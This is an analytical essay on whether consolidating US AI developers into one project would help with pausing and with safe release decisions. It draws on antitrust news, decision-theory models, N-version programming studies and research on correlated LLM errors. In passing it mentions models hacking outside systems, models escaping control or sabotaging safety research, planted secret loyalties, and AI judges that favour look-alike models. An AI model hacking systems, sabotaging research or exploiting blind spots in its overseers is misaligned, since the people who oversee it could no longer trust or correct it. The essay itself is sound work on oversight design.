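President Trump was hostile to a slowdown. He told reporters on September 13 that "whoever wins AI wins", and wrote the next day that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also called the people asking for a slowdown a negative force. Vice President Vance accepted that AI had risks but thought it odd that so many AI companies were begging for regulation, which felt to him like "a Trojan horse".

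On September 18, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, was brought under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids competitors from making agreements that restrain trade. The plaintiffs argue that if models improve more slowly, subscribers get less for the same monthly price. They want triple damages and a court order to end the alleged agreement.

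Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs' evidence comes almost entirely from public statements. The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew of the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as proof of intent. If courts accept this reasoning, a company that asks for permission to discuss a slowdown gives future plaintiffs evidence against it.

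The plaintiffs may still struggle to prove an agreement. The executives' posts supported slowing down in general terms, without naming a speed or a date, and the plaintiffs concede that shipped products do not yet show any effect. As of October 3, the court had not certified a class and none of the four companies had responded to the complaint. Their responses were due on October 14 and 15, and the court scheduled the first case conference for December 23.

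Washington's next step, the White House Accord of September 29, left the pace to the companies. Trump described it as "morally binding". The one-page text asks each company to set up four levels of checks, among them an assessor from outside and a committee of independent directors. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the matter as settled, while Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start".

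A merged company could slow down without such an agreement, because Section 1 applies to agreements between separate companies. But antitrust authorities or Congress would first have to allow the merger. A government willing to allow that could instead grant the much smaller waiver Amodei requested, so the lawsuit is a better argument for changing the law than for merging the companies.

### How much time do the measures buy?

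Anthropic then slowed down on its own in two limited ways. On November 30 Amodei announced that the company would wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it to make later models more capable. He called the rule an experiment and a small first step towards a speed limit (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

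Amodei also said that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to a passage quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Anthropic wanted better protection for the model's weights and better alignment, and no security incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

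Anthropic did pause alone, nine months after withdrawing its promise to do so. The pause lasted six weeks, short enough that a leading company might keep some of its lead. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, which suggests that investors were not alarmed, though a one-day rise can have many causes. The pause is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic would accept one long enough to make it fall behind its competitors.

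Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race, whereas Lifland's model puts the resulting delay to dangerous capabilities at only two or three days. That is plausible, because a training run that starts late can use what researchers discovered in the meantime. The two figures measure different things, since Anthropic may lose six weeks in the market even if dangerous capabilities arrive only a few days later. Neither measures the benefit Anthropic wanted from the delay, which was to start the run with safer weights and better alignment methods.

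Waiting periods do more in the same model because they interrupt the process by which each AI system helps to build the next. Lifland estimates their effect on two future milestones:

| Waiting period | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, kept up throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
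| 60–90 days, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

The figures are medians of wide ranges. In both rows, the delay is about one waiting period by the earlier milestone and nearly two by the later one, presumably because developers have had to wait more often by then.

Amodei wants a law that would start with a wait of 60 to 90 days and let a qualified agency extend it substantially. The law would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities, whereas Lifland's estimate generously assumes that the rule covers every incremental improvement. Under Amodei's version, a company might keep upgrading its AI researchers in steps too small to trigger the wait, so the real delay could be much shorter.

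On these figures, a merger would make a long pause easier. A company three months ahead that adopts the longer waiting period alone might lose its lead before the later milestone. A merged project 6 to 12 months ahead of China could be delayed by 3.5 to 5 months and still be ahead, though if its lead were only 6 months, it would have just a month or two left. The comparison is rough because a delay to a milestone in the model may not reduce the lead by the same amount.

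Faster progress makes leads harder to interpret. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-month lead would mean a bigger gap in capability than it used to, but safety researchers would have about half as long to study each improvement.

None of these measures would provide anything near the many years that Lifland thinks alignment needs. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing. A single project could carry out the initial pause with one order. A law covering every American developer could also impose the pause, but Congress would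 have to pass it and officials would have to check that each company obeyed.

### Would the people in charge want to stop?

Basu calls Amodei the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development, yet Amodei regards stopping as "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. A merger of American companies would make slowing down easier for someone with his views, but it would not remove any of these reasons or give him a new reason to stop.

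He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible. That promise is meaningful only if some result could change its leaders' minds, and they founded the company on the belief that careful development works. Mowshowitz says Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when doing so hurts the company, and sometimes does not. He agrees with Amodei that America's lead over China is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and that there are other ways to hold China back. If they are right, the threat from China should not prevent a moderate slowdown, but a leader who wants to continue can still cite it as a reason not to slow down.

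A privately owned monopoly would lose less from a delay than a competing company would, because its customers could not leave for a better model and a new model would partly replace sales of its old one. But its owners would still have to wait for the extra revenue, and they might have paid for the merger expecting it soon. Altman said in September that OpenAI would postpone its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests he expected public shareholders to make such decisions harder.

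Leaders can ignore bad news for reasons other than rivalry. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The executives may have feared that a delay would make them fall behind rivals, or they may have thought the warnings were wrong. A merger would help only in the first case.

Politicians might decide whether a national project pauses. In September 2026 the heads of four competing developers supported a slowdown and the president opposed it. If a national project had already absorbed their companies, they would have been working for him. As separate companies they could at least take voluntary steps, as Anthropic did. But a president who feared AI could also stop a national project quickly. Opinion in Washington is divided, and Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats,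 called that month for decisive action to slow development. A project's willingness to pause could therefore change with an election.

#### The decision to continue in 1945

Many Manhattan Project scientists joined because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. One of them was Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team. Late in 1944 James Chadwick, who led that team, told him of intelligence that Germany had abandoned its bomb programme. Rotblat decided that he no longer had a reason to be there and left in December, about five months before Germany surrendered. Almost all of his colleagues stayed. They tested the bomb in July 1945, and the United States dropped two on Japan in August.

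Rotblat later recalled asking other scientists why they had not stopped. The most common answer was curiosity. They wanted to know whether their calculations were right before they debated what to do with the result. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some had doubts but feared for their careers. None of these motives depended on competition with Germany, so they remained when that competition ended.

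Rotblat's departure prompted little argument inside the project. Chadwick asked him not to discuss his real reason, and Rotblat told colleagues he was worried about his wife in Poland. A scientist who resigned from one of several AI companies could speak publicly or join a competitor. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on safety at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and publicly accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

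The comparison with AI is imperfect. The country was still at war, and no one was asking most of the scientists to stop on the grounds that the bomb might escape their control. AI developers have a stronger personal reason to pause if they think their system could kill them. But many AI researchers are curious whether their methods will work, and officials would have other uses for a finished AGI even if China gave up.

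This adds weight to Davidson and Hadshar's worry that politicians who merged the companies to beat China would struggle to defend a pause. A comfortable lead ought to make pausing easier, but opponents could present the same lead as a victory the project was about to throw away. Supporters of consolidation could reduce this problem by giving the project a different purpose from the start, such as building AGI only when it can do so safely, and by requiring its leaders to justify at fixed points why it should continue. If the project needs new approval for each larger training run, it will pause when decision-makers can't decide, instead of continuing until someone orders it to stop.

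### If the only project stops, who continues the safety research?

A pause gains useful time only if safety researchers can keep working during it. Suppose they need three more years to make a certain kind of system safe, and developers are two years from building it. If capability work stops for a year while safety work continues, both finish at the same time. If both stop for a year, safety work will still be a year behind when they restart.

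If one of several developers shuts everything down, researchers elsewhere keep studying models of similar ability. Capability research also continues elsewhere, which is why a lone pause achieves so little. If a sole project shut everything down, both kinds of research would stop. UK AISI did not resume most of its testing until about two months after it reported the July incident. If the world's only frontier developer halted all its research for that long, nobody would learn anything from frontier models in the meantime.

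If Amodei is right that researchers learn far more from today's models than they did from those of 2023, outsiders with only older models could not replace the work of a closed project. They could still develop theory and improve security, and some methods they tested on small models would probably carry over to larger ones.

Few dangers require a project to stop everything. If the concern is that the next model will be too capable, the project can cancel that model's pretraining and continue to study the models it has. Researchers and chips from that run could then move to safety work. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post points out that Anthropic is already moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. Its 14-day rule similarly restricts only capability research.

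That distinction is hard to enforce. A better method for finding errors in a model's reasoning may help researchers align it and make it more capable. Staff who want to continue capability work could describe it as safety research, and a sole project would have no competitor to complain. Limiting the computing power available for all AI research would be easier to check, but would also slow some safety work. Lifland prefers caps on research computing power to rules that block a model until its safeguards improve.

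Pausing would be most difficult if a model might already be escaping control or sabotaging the research. Its developer might have to shut it down and stop trusting the work it had done, including its safety work. If there were several companies, the others could continue with models that did not share the fault. A sole project could continue only if it had kept an older or independently trained model that its staff still trusted, along with people who knew how to use it. Otherwise, its leaders would have to either stop almost all frontier safety research or rely on a system they suspected, which would give them a reason to delay the shutdown.

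## Are fewer mistakes made when one body decides or when several do?

Leaders who are in no hurry and want to be careful can still misread the evidence and release a dangerous model. How often that happens depends partly on how many people have to agree. In the 1980s the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz modelled this problem to compare central planning with markets, and their model also fits the choice between one AGI project and several.

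### Reviewers in series and in parallel

Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, assume that everyone who judges proposals makes mistakes. Each proposal is either good or bad, and each reviewer accepts or rejects it. A reviewer accepts a good proposal with probability *p*₁ and a bad one with a lower probability *p*₂. In the simplest version of their model, all reviewers are equally able and their mistakes are independent, so one reviewer's mistake about a proposal does not make the next reviewer more likely to repeat it.

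In a hierarchy, a proposal must pass every reviewer. If two reviewers each independently accept it with probability *p*, it gets through with probability *p*². In a polyarchy, one acceptance is enough, so the proposal fails only if both reviewers reject it, and it gets through with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)². If the reviewers are fallible, this probability is higher than the hierarchy's by 2*p*(1 − *p*), so a polyarchy accepts more good proposals and also more bad ones.

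Now let the proposal be the release of an AI model. Suppose a reviewer passes a safe model 90 percent of the time and an unsafe one 20 percent of the time, and that 950 of every 1,000 models are safe:

| Arrangement | Safe models passed | Unsafe models passed | Safe releases, out of 950 | Unsafe releases, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90% | 20% | 855 | 10 |
| Two in series (hierarchy) | 81% | 4% | About 770 | 2 |
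| Two in parallel (polyarchy) | 99% | 36% | About 940 | 18 |

The hierarchy prevents 16 more unsafe releases than the polyarchy, but it also blocks 171 more safe ones. It is better if an unsafe release does more than about 11 times as much harm as a safe release does good.

Sah and Stiglitz explain the choice in terms of mixed reviews. Both arrangements accept a proposal that both reviewers like and reject one that both dislike, so they differ only when the reviewers disagree. If a share *α* of proposals is good, a good one gains *z*₁ and a bad one loses *z*₂, then a polyarchy does better when

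*α* *z*₁ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) > (1 − *α*) *z*₂ *p*₂(1 − *p*₂).

A polyarchy does better if reviewers are more likely to reject a good proposal than to accept a bad one, assuming that good and bad proposals are equally common and that the gain from a good one equals the loss from a bad one.

In a working-paper version, Sah and Stiglitz (1984) wrote that the conditions favouring polyarchies "appear to be more plausible". But they were thinking of investments, where a bad choice loses money. A developer that wrongly rejects a safe model can usually test it again and release it later, but it might be unable to undo the release of an unsafe one. This favours a hierarchy for the most dangerous decisions.

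Reviewers may also adjust their standards to how they are organized. In the 1985 paper, firms in a polyarchy are stricter than reviewers in a hierarchy because nobody will recheck a firm's decision and other firms have already rejected some of the proposals it sees. If two reviewers in series relaxed until each passed 45 percent of unsafe models, together they would pass about 20 percent, no better than one careful reviewer. Competing developers might therefore be more careful than the simple calculation suggests, although racing pushes them to be less careful.

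### How many approvals should a release need?

A project can choose a rule between requiring unanimity and letting any one reviewer decide. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, study committees of *n* members that accept a proposal if at least *k* approve. They find that a committee should require more approvals when the proposals are worse or a bad choice would do more harm.

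Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, explains that the best rule is to require the smallest number of approvals at which going ahead has a positive expected value. In the release example, the odds that a model is safe start at 19 to 1. Reviewers approve 90 percent of safe models and 20 percent of unsafe ones, so each approval multiplies the odds by 4.5 and each refusal divides them by 8. If four out of five reviewers approve, the odds become 19 × 4.5⁴ ÷ 8, or about 974 to 1.

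If an unsafe release does 100 times as much harm as a safe one does good, four approvals out of five are enough. If it does 1,000 times as much harm, all five reviewers must approve. Above about 35,000 times, the project should not release the model even if everyone approves, because five fallible reviewers cannot provide enough assurance. For an irreversible catastrophe, better tests may matter more than any voting rule.

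Sah and Stiglitz describe an economy with many firms as roughly "a polyarchy of hierarchies". The AI industry has the same shape, since a model may have to pass several people inside a company, but each company can release its own. Suppose three companies with two reviewers each are deciding whether to release models that pose the same danger. The same six people could instead work for one project:

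| Arrangement | Chance that a safe model gets through | Chance that an unsafe model gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies, each needing both its reviewers to approve | 99.3% | 11.5% |
| One project that needs all six to approve | 53.1% | 0.006% |
| One project that needs any four of the six | 98.4% | 1.7% |
| One project that keeps only two reviewers and needs both | 81% | 4% |

The panel that requires four of its six reviewers to approve blocks most of the unsafe releases that the separate companies would allow, and it still passes nearly all the safe models. Requiring all six to approve would block about half the safe models.

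A panel requires more reviews than a chain of reviewers because every member examines every model, while later reviewers in a chain see only the models that earlier reviewers have passed. But panel members can work at the same time. Sah and Stiglitz find that a hierarchy has the longest delays. Such delays matter less to a project with no close competitor.

### A test on mutual funds

*Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance* (Csaszar, 2012) tested the model on 609 American mutual funds that made 153,457 decisions to buy a stock between late 2004 and early 2007. Funds suit this test because they report their holdings, so a researcher can count the good stocks they passed over as well as the bad ones they bought. Some funds had one manager. Csaszar used analysts' descriptions to separate the rest into funds whose managers decided jointly and funds whose managers each bought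 stocks independently. He then compared each fund's mistakes with those of 100,000 random portfolios drawn from the stocks it might have bought.

The results matched the model's predictions. Funds with independent managers bought about 26 stocks a quarter on average, compared with 16 for funds that decided jointly. They missed fewer of the stocks that later beat the average, but bought more of those that did worse. How a fund made decisions explained only a small part of the variation between funds, and the two kinds of error added up to about the same total under every structure.

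That total probably reflects how hard it is to predict share prices. If two reviewers cannot distinguish good proposals from bad and each accepts half of both, a hierarchy accepts 25 percent of each kind and a polyarchy 75 percent. The structure then determines only which mistake they make more often. Reviewers of AI models would have the same problem if unsafe models behaved as well as safe ones during tests. Csaszar also excluded the few funds with intermediate voting rules, so the study does not show whether panels like the four-out-of-six one work as well as the calculation suggests.

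### The most optimistic developer decides

Competing developers resemble a polyarchy when any one of them can release a dangerous system. If several companies reach the same dangerous capability at about the same time, and all but the most optimistic one decide against releasing it, it still gets released.

*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) describes this as a general problem for groups whose members can each act alone. In the mid-nineteenth century, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. One landowner, Thomas Austin, thought a few would do little harm and imported them in 1859. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

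In one model, each person estimates the value of an action and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The estimates have normally distributed random errors with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, one person acting alone goes ahead by mistake 16 percent of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50 percent. Everyone in the model wants what is best for the group, so the problem would remain even if AI companies stopped competing for customers.

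By the same formula, merging three American companies while a Chinese developer stayed outside would reduce the number of decision-makers from four to two and the chance of a mistaken release from 50 to 29 percent. Lowering it to 16 percent would require a single decision-maker for the whole world.

Combining people's judgements helps more than reducing the number of deciders. Bostrom and colleagues note that a group could avoid the unilateralist's curse by letting its tallest member decide, but it would still be exposed to that person's errors. If four people instead acted on the average of their independent estimates, the chance of a mistaken release would fall to about 2 percent. A merged project could do this routinely, but so could separate companies if they agreed to be bound by the result.

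Companies can also correct for the curse by demanding stronger evidence when others face the same choice. In one of the paper's examples, a person acting alone should go ahead if the estimated benefit is above zero. The threshold rises to 0.54 with two people and to 1 with four. A careful company should therefore treat its rivals' refusal to release a similar model as a reason to doubt its own judgement.

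However, stopping people from acting alone prevents some good actions. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) concede that it is "not at all clear" whether universal conformity would have done more good than harm in the past. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* quotes this concession and lists people who did good by acting alone, including Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, and Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who judged a warning of an American missile attack to be false.

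These examples mostly support letting one person try an idea or refuse to take part in something dangerous. Hospitals could have abandoned handwashing if it had failed, and Petrov helped prevent an irreversible action. Sah expects long chains of approval to block unfamiliar ideas, and notes that Xerox was almost the only major office-equipment company to see a market for photocopying. A merged project could therefore require several approvals to release a model but only one to fund a safety experiment or investigate a warning.

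### Can one careful project rescue the rest?

Developers also build different systems, each with its own hidden flaws, so more projects can mean more disasters even if every developer judges the risks equally well. The commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's essay made this point by comparing each new AGI to a ball drawn from an urn.

The commenter thinks a misaligned system could do more harm than an aligned one could prevent, because people are easy to kill or threaten and engineered pandemics may be easier to start than to stop. An aligned system that arrived three months before a misaligned one would therefore provide little protection. On this view, developers should build as few systems as possible, inspect each one carefully, and use any aligned system for alignment research before building another.

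The co-author who suggested that "one good apple saves the bunch" adds that a responsible laboratory might prove that safe practices are commercially viable, leaving other companies without an excuse. The commenter guessed that a shared alignment method would have a 75 percent chance of meaningfully changing the risk of catastrophe. The commenter's guesses were lower for experimental evidence that ordinary training produces power-seeking AI (30 percent) and for better practices (20 percent).

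A simple calculation shows how much the reply depends on the rescue being reliable. Suppose each project has a 5 percent risk of causing a disaster and a 40 percent chance of finding an alignment method, and that all these chances are independent. Let *r* be the probability that a method found by any project prevents the disaster, whichever project would have caused it. The overall risk is then:

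| Chance that a discovered method prevents the disaster (*r*) | One project | Two projects | Five projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 9.8% | 22.6% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 6.6% | 12.2% |
| 1 | 3% | 3.5% | 1.8% |

Five projects are safer than one only if *r* is above about 0.93. The discovery would have to come in time, its owner would have to share it, and even the most careless developer would have to use it. But the calculation assumes that the merged project is as careful as each of the five. If merging raised that project's risk to 15 percent, five projects would be safer at any *r* above about 0.5.

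Events in 2026 partly tested whether evidence from one developer changes what others do. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, other companies were prompted to look for similar incidents, and the industry promised more outside scrutiny. But the White House Accord let each company set its own pace. Proof that ordinary training produces power-seeking AI might have a stronger effect, but the commenter expects such evidence to be unclear and disputed.

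The co-author later became more worried about racing, but still thought two projects would be better than six and probably better than one. In the table, two projects are always riskier than one. A second project nearly doubles the risk if a discovered method never prevents the disaster, but raises it only from 3 to 3.5 percent if the method always does. The authors also oppose a monopoly because of the power it would have, which the calculation leaves out.

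### When does a second reviewer count?

A merged project gains from having several reviewers only if each one examines the evidence, can refuse approval, and decides independently of the others. If the second reviewer in the release example always endorsed the first one's decision, an unsafe model would get through 20 percent of the time instead of 4 percent.

A director could also weaken a hierarchy. If a panel refuses a model and the director sends it to a second panel, intending to release it if either approves, the two panels form a polyarchy. Repeated submissions have a similar effect. In Sah and Stiglitz's model no reviewer sees the same proposal twice, but a developer can make small changes to a refused AI model and resubmit it. If two reviewers in series judged each version afresh, an AI model that kept its dangerous flaw through five submissions would have an 18 percent chance of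 being approved at least once.

If the director can overrule every refusal, the project in effect has only one reviewer. Sah compares concentrated authority to giving all of one's savings to a single investment manager instead of dividing them among several. The average return may be the same, but very good and very bad results are both more likely. A project that cannot recover from a very bad result has more reason than an investor to avoid that risk. It could give its reviewers authority that the director cannot override. The US Navy's submarine safety programme tries to do this by separating technical decisions from responsibility for cost and schedule.

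Independence is harder to arrange, because colleagues who use the same tests may miss the same flaws. If the second reviewer copied the first one's verdict half the time and judged independently otherwise, the pair would pass 12 percent of unsafe models. Shared mistakes also make separate companies less dangerous as a group than the polyarchy formula implies, because the companies would tend to release the same unsafe models. If all reviewers made identical mistakes, a hierarchy and a polyarchy would both pass 20 percent. To get closer to 4 percent, a merged project would need reviewers who choose their own tests and record their verdicts before hearing anyone else's.

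## Would one project's blind spots go unnoticed?

Reviewers who choose their own tests can still overlook the same flaw if they all learned their methods in the same place. This is the monoculture objection to a merger. A single project would probably train its models from one pretrained base, test them with one set of tools and use some of them to check the rest. A defect in the base could affect both the model under review and the AI reviewer, so the reviewer might not recognise it.

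The staff could also share blind spots. People who had worked with a method for years would tend to trust it, and newcomers would learn it from them. Their agreement that a model was safe would be weak evidence unless at least one of them could have noticed the danger. Today a rival has the skill to find a flaw and a commercial reason to publicise it, but if there were only one project, nobody outside it would have a comparable model to experiment on. Forethought adds that someone in a single project could probably give its models secret loyalties with less risk of discovery.

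The strength of the objection depends on how much the developers' blind spots already overlap. Suppose each team that examines a model catches half of all its flaws. If the teams' misses are independent, four teams together miss 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent. Now suppose that 30 percent of flaws are invisible to every team, because all of them rely on tests that cannot reveal those flaws. Each team still catches half of the total, so it must catch about 71 percent of the visible ones:

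| Teams | Flaws missed if misses are independent | Flaws missed if 30% are invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 36% |
| 4 | 6% | 30% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 30% |

A merger that replaced four teams with one would raise the share of missed flaws by 44 percentage points if the teams had missed flaws independently, but by only about 20 points if they already shared the blind spot. A merger could also do harm while keeping all four teams. If they adopted common tools that hid 45 percent of flaws from everyone, together they would miss 45 percent, even if each team on its own was as good as before.

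### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers have been testing the independence assumption since the 1980s. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system runs them all and uses the majority answer. This works best if the programs fail independently. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether they do.

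Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that used radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. They agreed not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million more cases and checked the answers against a trusted reference version. Twenty-three of the programs were right more than 99.9 percent of the time, and six of those never failed. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, and eight failed together in two of those. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 cases in which at least two programs failed.

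The students did not appear to have copied from their classmates, and the common faults that Knight and Leveson first examined all involved programs from both universities. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles gives the same result as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. About half the faults appeared in more than one program. The student with the most experience of similar professional work also made several of the common mistakes.

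Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They also suggested that testing removes unusual mistakes first and leaves the common ones. If that also happens in AI, a developer who keeps retraining a model until its tests find no flaws will be left with the flaws those tests cannot detect. A competitor with similar tests would probably be left with similar flaws.

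They warned that the result came from one small program and might not apply to others. A later study found a similar result when AI systems wrote the same program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to five coding systems running 23 models from several companies. The systems produced 48 programs that passed the first 200 tests. In the million-case trial, at least two programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Many of the programs had the same geometric error. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they measured the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

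### Several versions or one good one?

Overlapping failures reduce the value of variety but don't necessarily eliminate it. Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, asked whether developers should build several ordinary programs or put the same effort into one excellent one. He concluded that diverse programs running in parallel are much more reliable than the best single program, especially where failure is expensive.

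Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, checked Hatton's argument against Knight and Leveson's data. On average, a single program failed about 698 times in a million, while a majority vote among three programs failed about 37 times, or 19 times less often. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed over 600 times less often. The students' common mistakes therefore removed most of the theoretical benefit of voting, but the remaining benefit was still large.

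In a second experiment, with less encouraging results, voting systems failed between 2 and 64 times less often than single programs, depending on the test conditions, and voting helped least where the single programs were most reliable. In Knight and Leveson's data, by contrast, removing the worst programs eventually made voting more beneficial. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that nobody can predict which pattern a new case will follow, so Hatton's advice is unsafe as a general rule. Variety among AI developers might likewise become more or less valuable as their safety methods improve.

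*N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) reports an argument by the computer scientist Lui Sha that a team with a fixed budget should almost always spend it on one reliable program rather than several different ones. A merged AGI project would face a similar choice between training a second, independent model and spending more on testing the first.

Ron and colleagues found that voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures per million from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group failed 419 times, because two sound programs could outvote one with an unusual fault. Voting could not help when two of the three had the same fault. But all 11 of the OpenAI Codex programs that passed the first tests then got every case right, so a customer who picked one of them would not have needed a vote.

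But Ron and colleagues could identify the perfect programs only because they had a reference version that gave the right answers. Alignment has no such reference, so a government planning a merger could not reliably pick the project with the fewest hidden flaws. Separate AI developers also cannot outvote a company that releases a dangerous model, so their variety helps only if they examine one another's models or if one company's discovery leads the others to check their own.

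### Researchers who agree too soon

Merging laboratories would also let researchers see one another's results sooner, but in a computer simulation, the philosopher Kevin Zollman found that this can make a group less likely to reach the right answer. His paper, *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007), uses a model that economists developed to study how people learn from their neighbours.

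*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) uses an example about doctors to show how a whole group can miss an error. An old drug is known to work 50 percent of the time. A new one works 50.1 percent of the time, but the doctors think its success rate could be either 50.1 or 49.9 percent. Each doctor starts with a random degree of confidence that the new drug is better. In every round, doctors give a batch of patients whichever drug they prefer, then revise their confidence using their own results and those of the doctors they are connected to. Results from the old drug teach them nothing, since they already know how well it works. If every doctor gives up on the new drug, nobody will discover that it is better.

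In a fully connected group, a run of unlucky results with the new drug reaches every doctor at once, and they may all abandon it. If the doctors form a ring and each hears from only two neighbours, some keep using the drug, and their later results can persuade the others to return to it. The ring takes longer to agree but is more often right. By analogy, a merged project might drop a promising alignment method everywhere after a few disappointing experiments, while a separate company that had not heard about them would still be trying it.

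Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner repeated the simulation under many more conditions, running each at least 10,000 times. The ring had a noticeable advantage only when the group was small, each batch of data was small and the two drugs were almost equally good. On easier problems, limited communication only slowed the group down. In a 2016 preprint of the paper, they called reducing communication "a robustly poor recommendation" for real researchers.

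Alignment research may be one of the hard cases. Only a few organisations have frontier models, some experiments are too slow or expensive to repeat often, and nobody knows how much better one approach is than another. But the model does not show that researchers have to work for separate companies. Rosenstock and colleagues note that Zollman found a similar benefit when researchers started out with opinions that were hard to change. A merged project could get some of this benefit by collecting more data before abandoning a method.

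Sharing conclusions without the evidence behind them is more dangerous. Zollman's *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025) surveys the later research and finds no simple relationship between how closely a group is connected and how accurate its beliefs are. One well-studied problem is the information cascade, in which people announce their opinions in turn and each sensibly gives weight to those who spoke before.

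Suppose people announce their answers one at a time, and each person's private evidence points to the right answer 70 percent of the time. Once one answer leads by two, everyone after that should agree with it whatever their own evidence suggests, so later announcements add no new information. The group has about a 16 percent chance of settling on the wrong answer, however many people join it. If 25 people each voted using only their own evidence, the majority would be wrong about 2 percent of the time.

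Laboratory experiments mostly confirm that groups waste information in this way, though some people trust their own evidence more than the theory predicts, which helps those who decide after them. In a merged project, a junior researcher who knows only that three senior colleagues consider a model safe may assume that each checked it independently. Competing companies can also fall into cascades if they copy one another's public decisions without seeing the data.

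### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

Developers increasingly use AI models to grade, monitor and test other models, so it matters whether the models have the same weaknesses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers that 71 models gave to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If they had picked among the three wrong options at random, they would have agreed a third of the time. In a larger set of 349 models, the rate was 42 percent, compared with about 13 percent by chance.

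Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so two people who had never met would often choose the same one, and would do so more often than if they chose at random. The figures therefore do not prove that the models have a common origin. But whatever the cause, a reviewer who finds the same wrong answer tempting is a poor check. Kim and colleagues found that a model judging weaker models overestimated their accuracy because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. The effect was strongest for models from the judge's own company.

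Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a more careful measure of similarity. They start from

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance)/(1 − agreement expected by chance).

Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right or both be wrong in 82 percent of cases by chance alone. If they actually match in 91 percent of cases, their similarity score is 0.5. A score of 0 means their mistakes overlap no more than chance would produce, and 1 means they always match. Goel and colleagues' version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for how confident each model was.

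Goel and colleagues then had nine models grade the written answers of 39 others. Even after adjusting for differences in accuracy, they found that the judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. One Qwen judge marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a larger Llama model's, although on a multiple-choice version of the test the Qwen model had scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51. A merged project that relied on its own family of models for oversight would risk the same bias, and it might have no unrelated model of similar ability to use instead.

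Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Kim and colleagues found the same trend. If it continues, review by a competitor's model will provide less protection when people find it hardest to check the work themselves.

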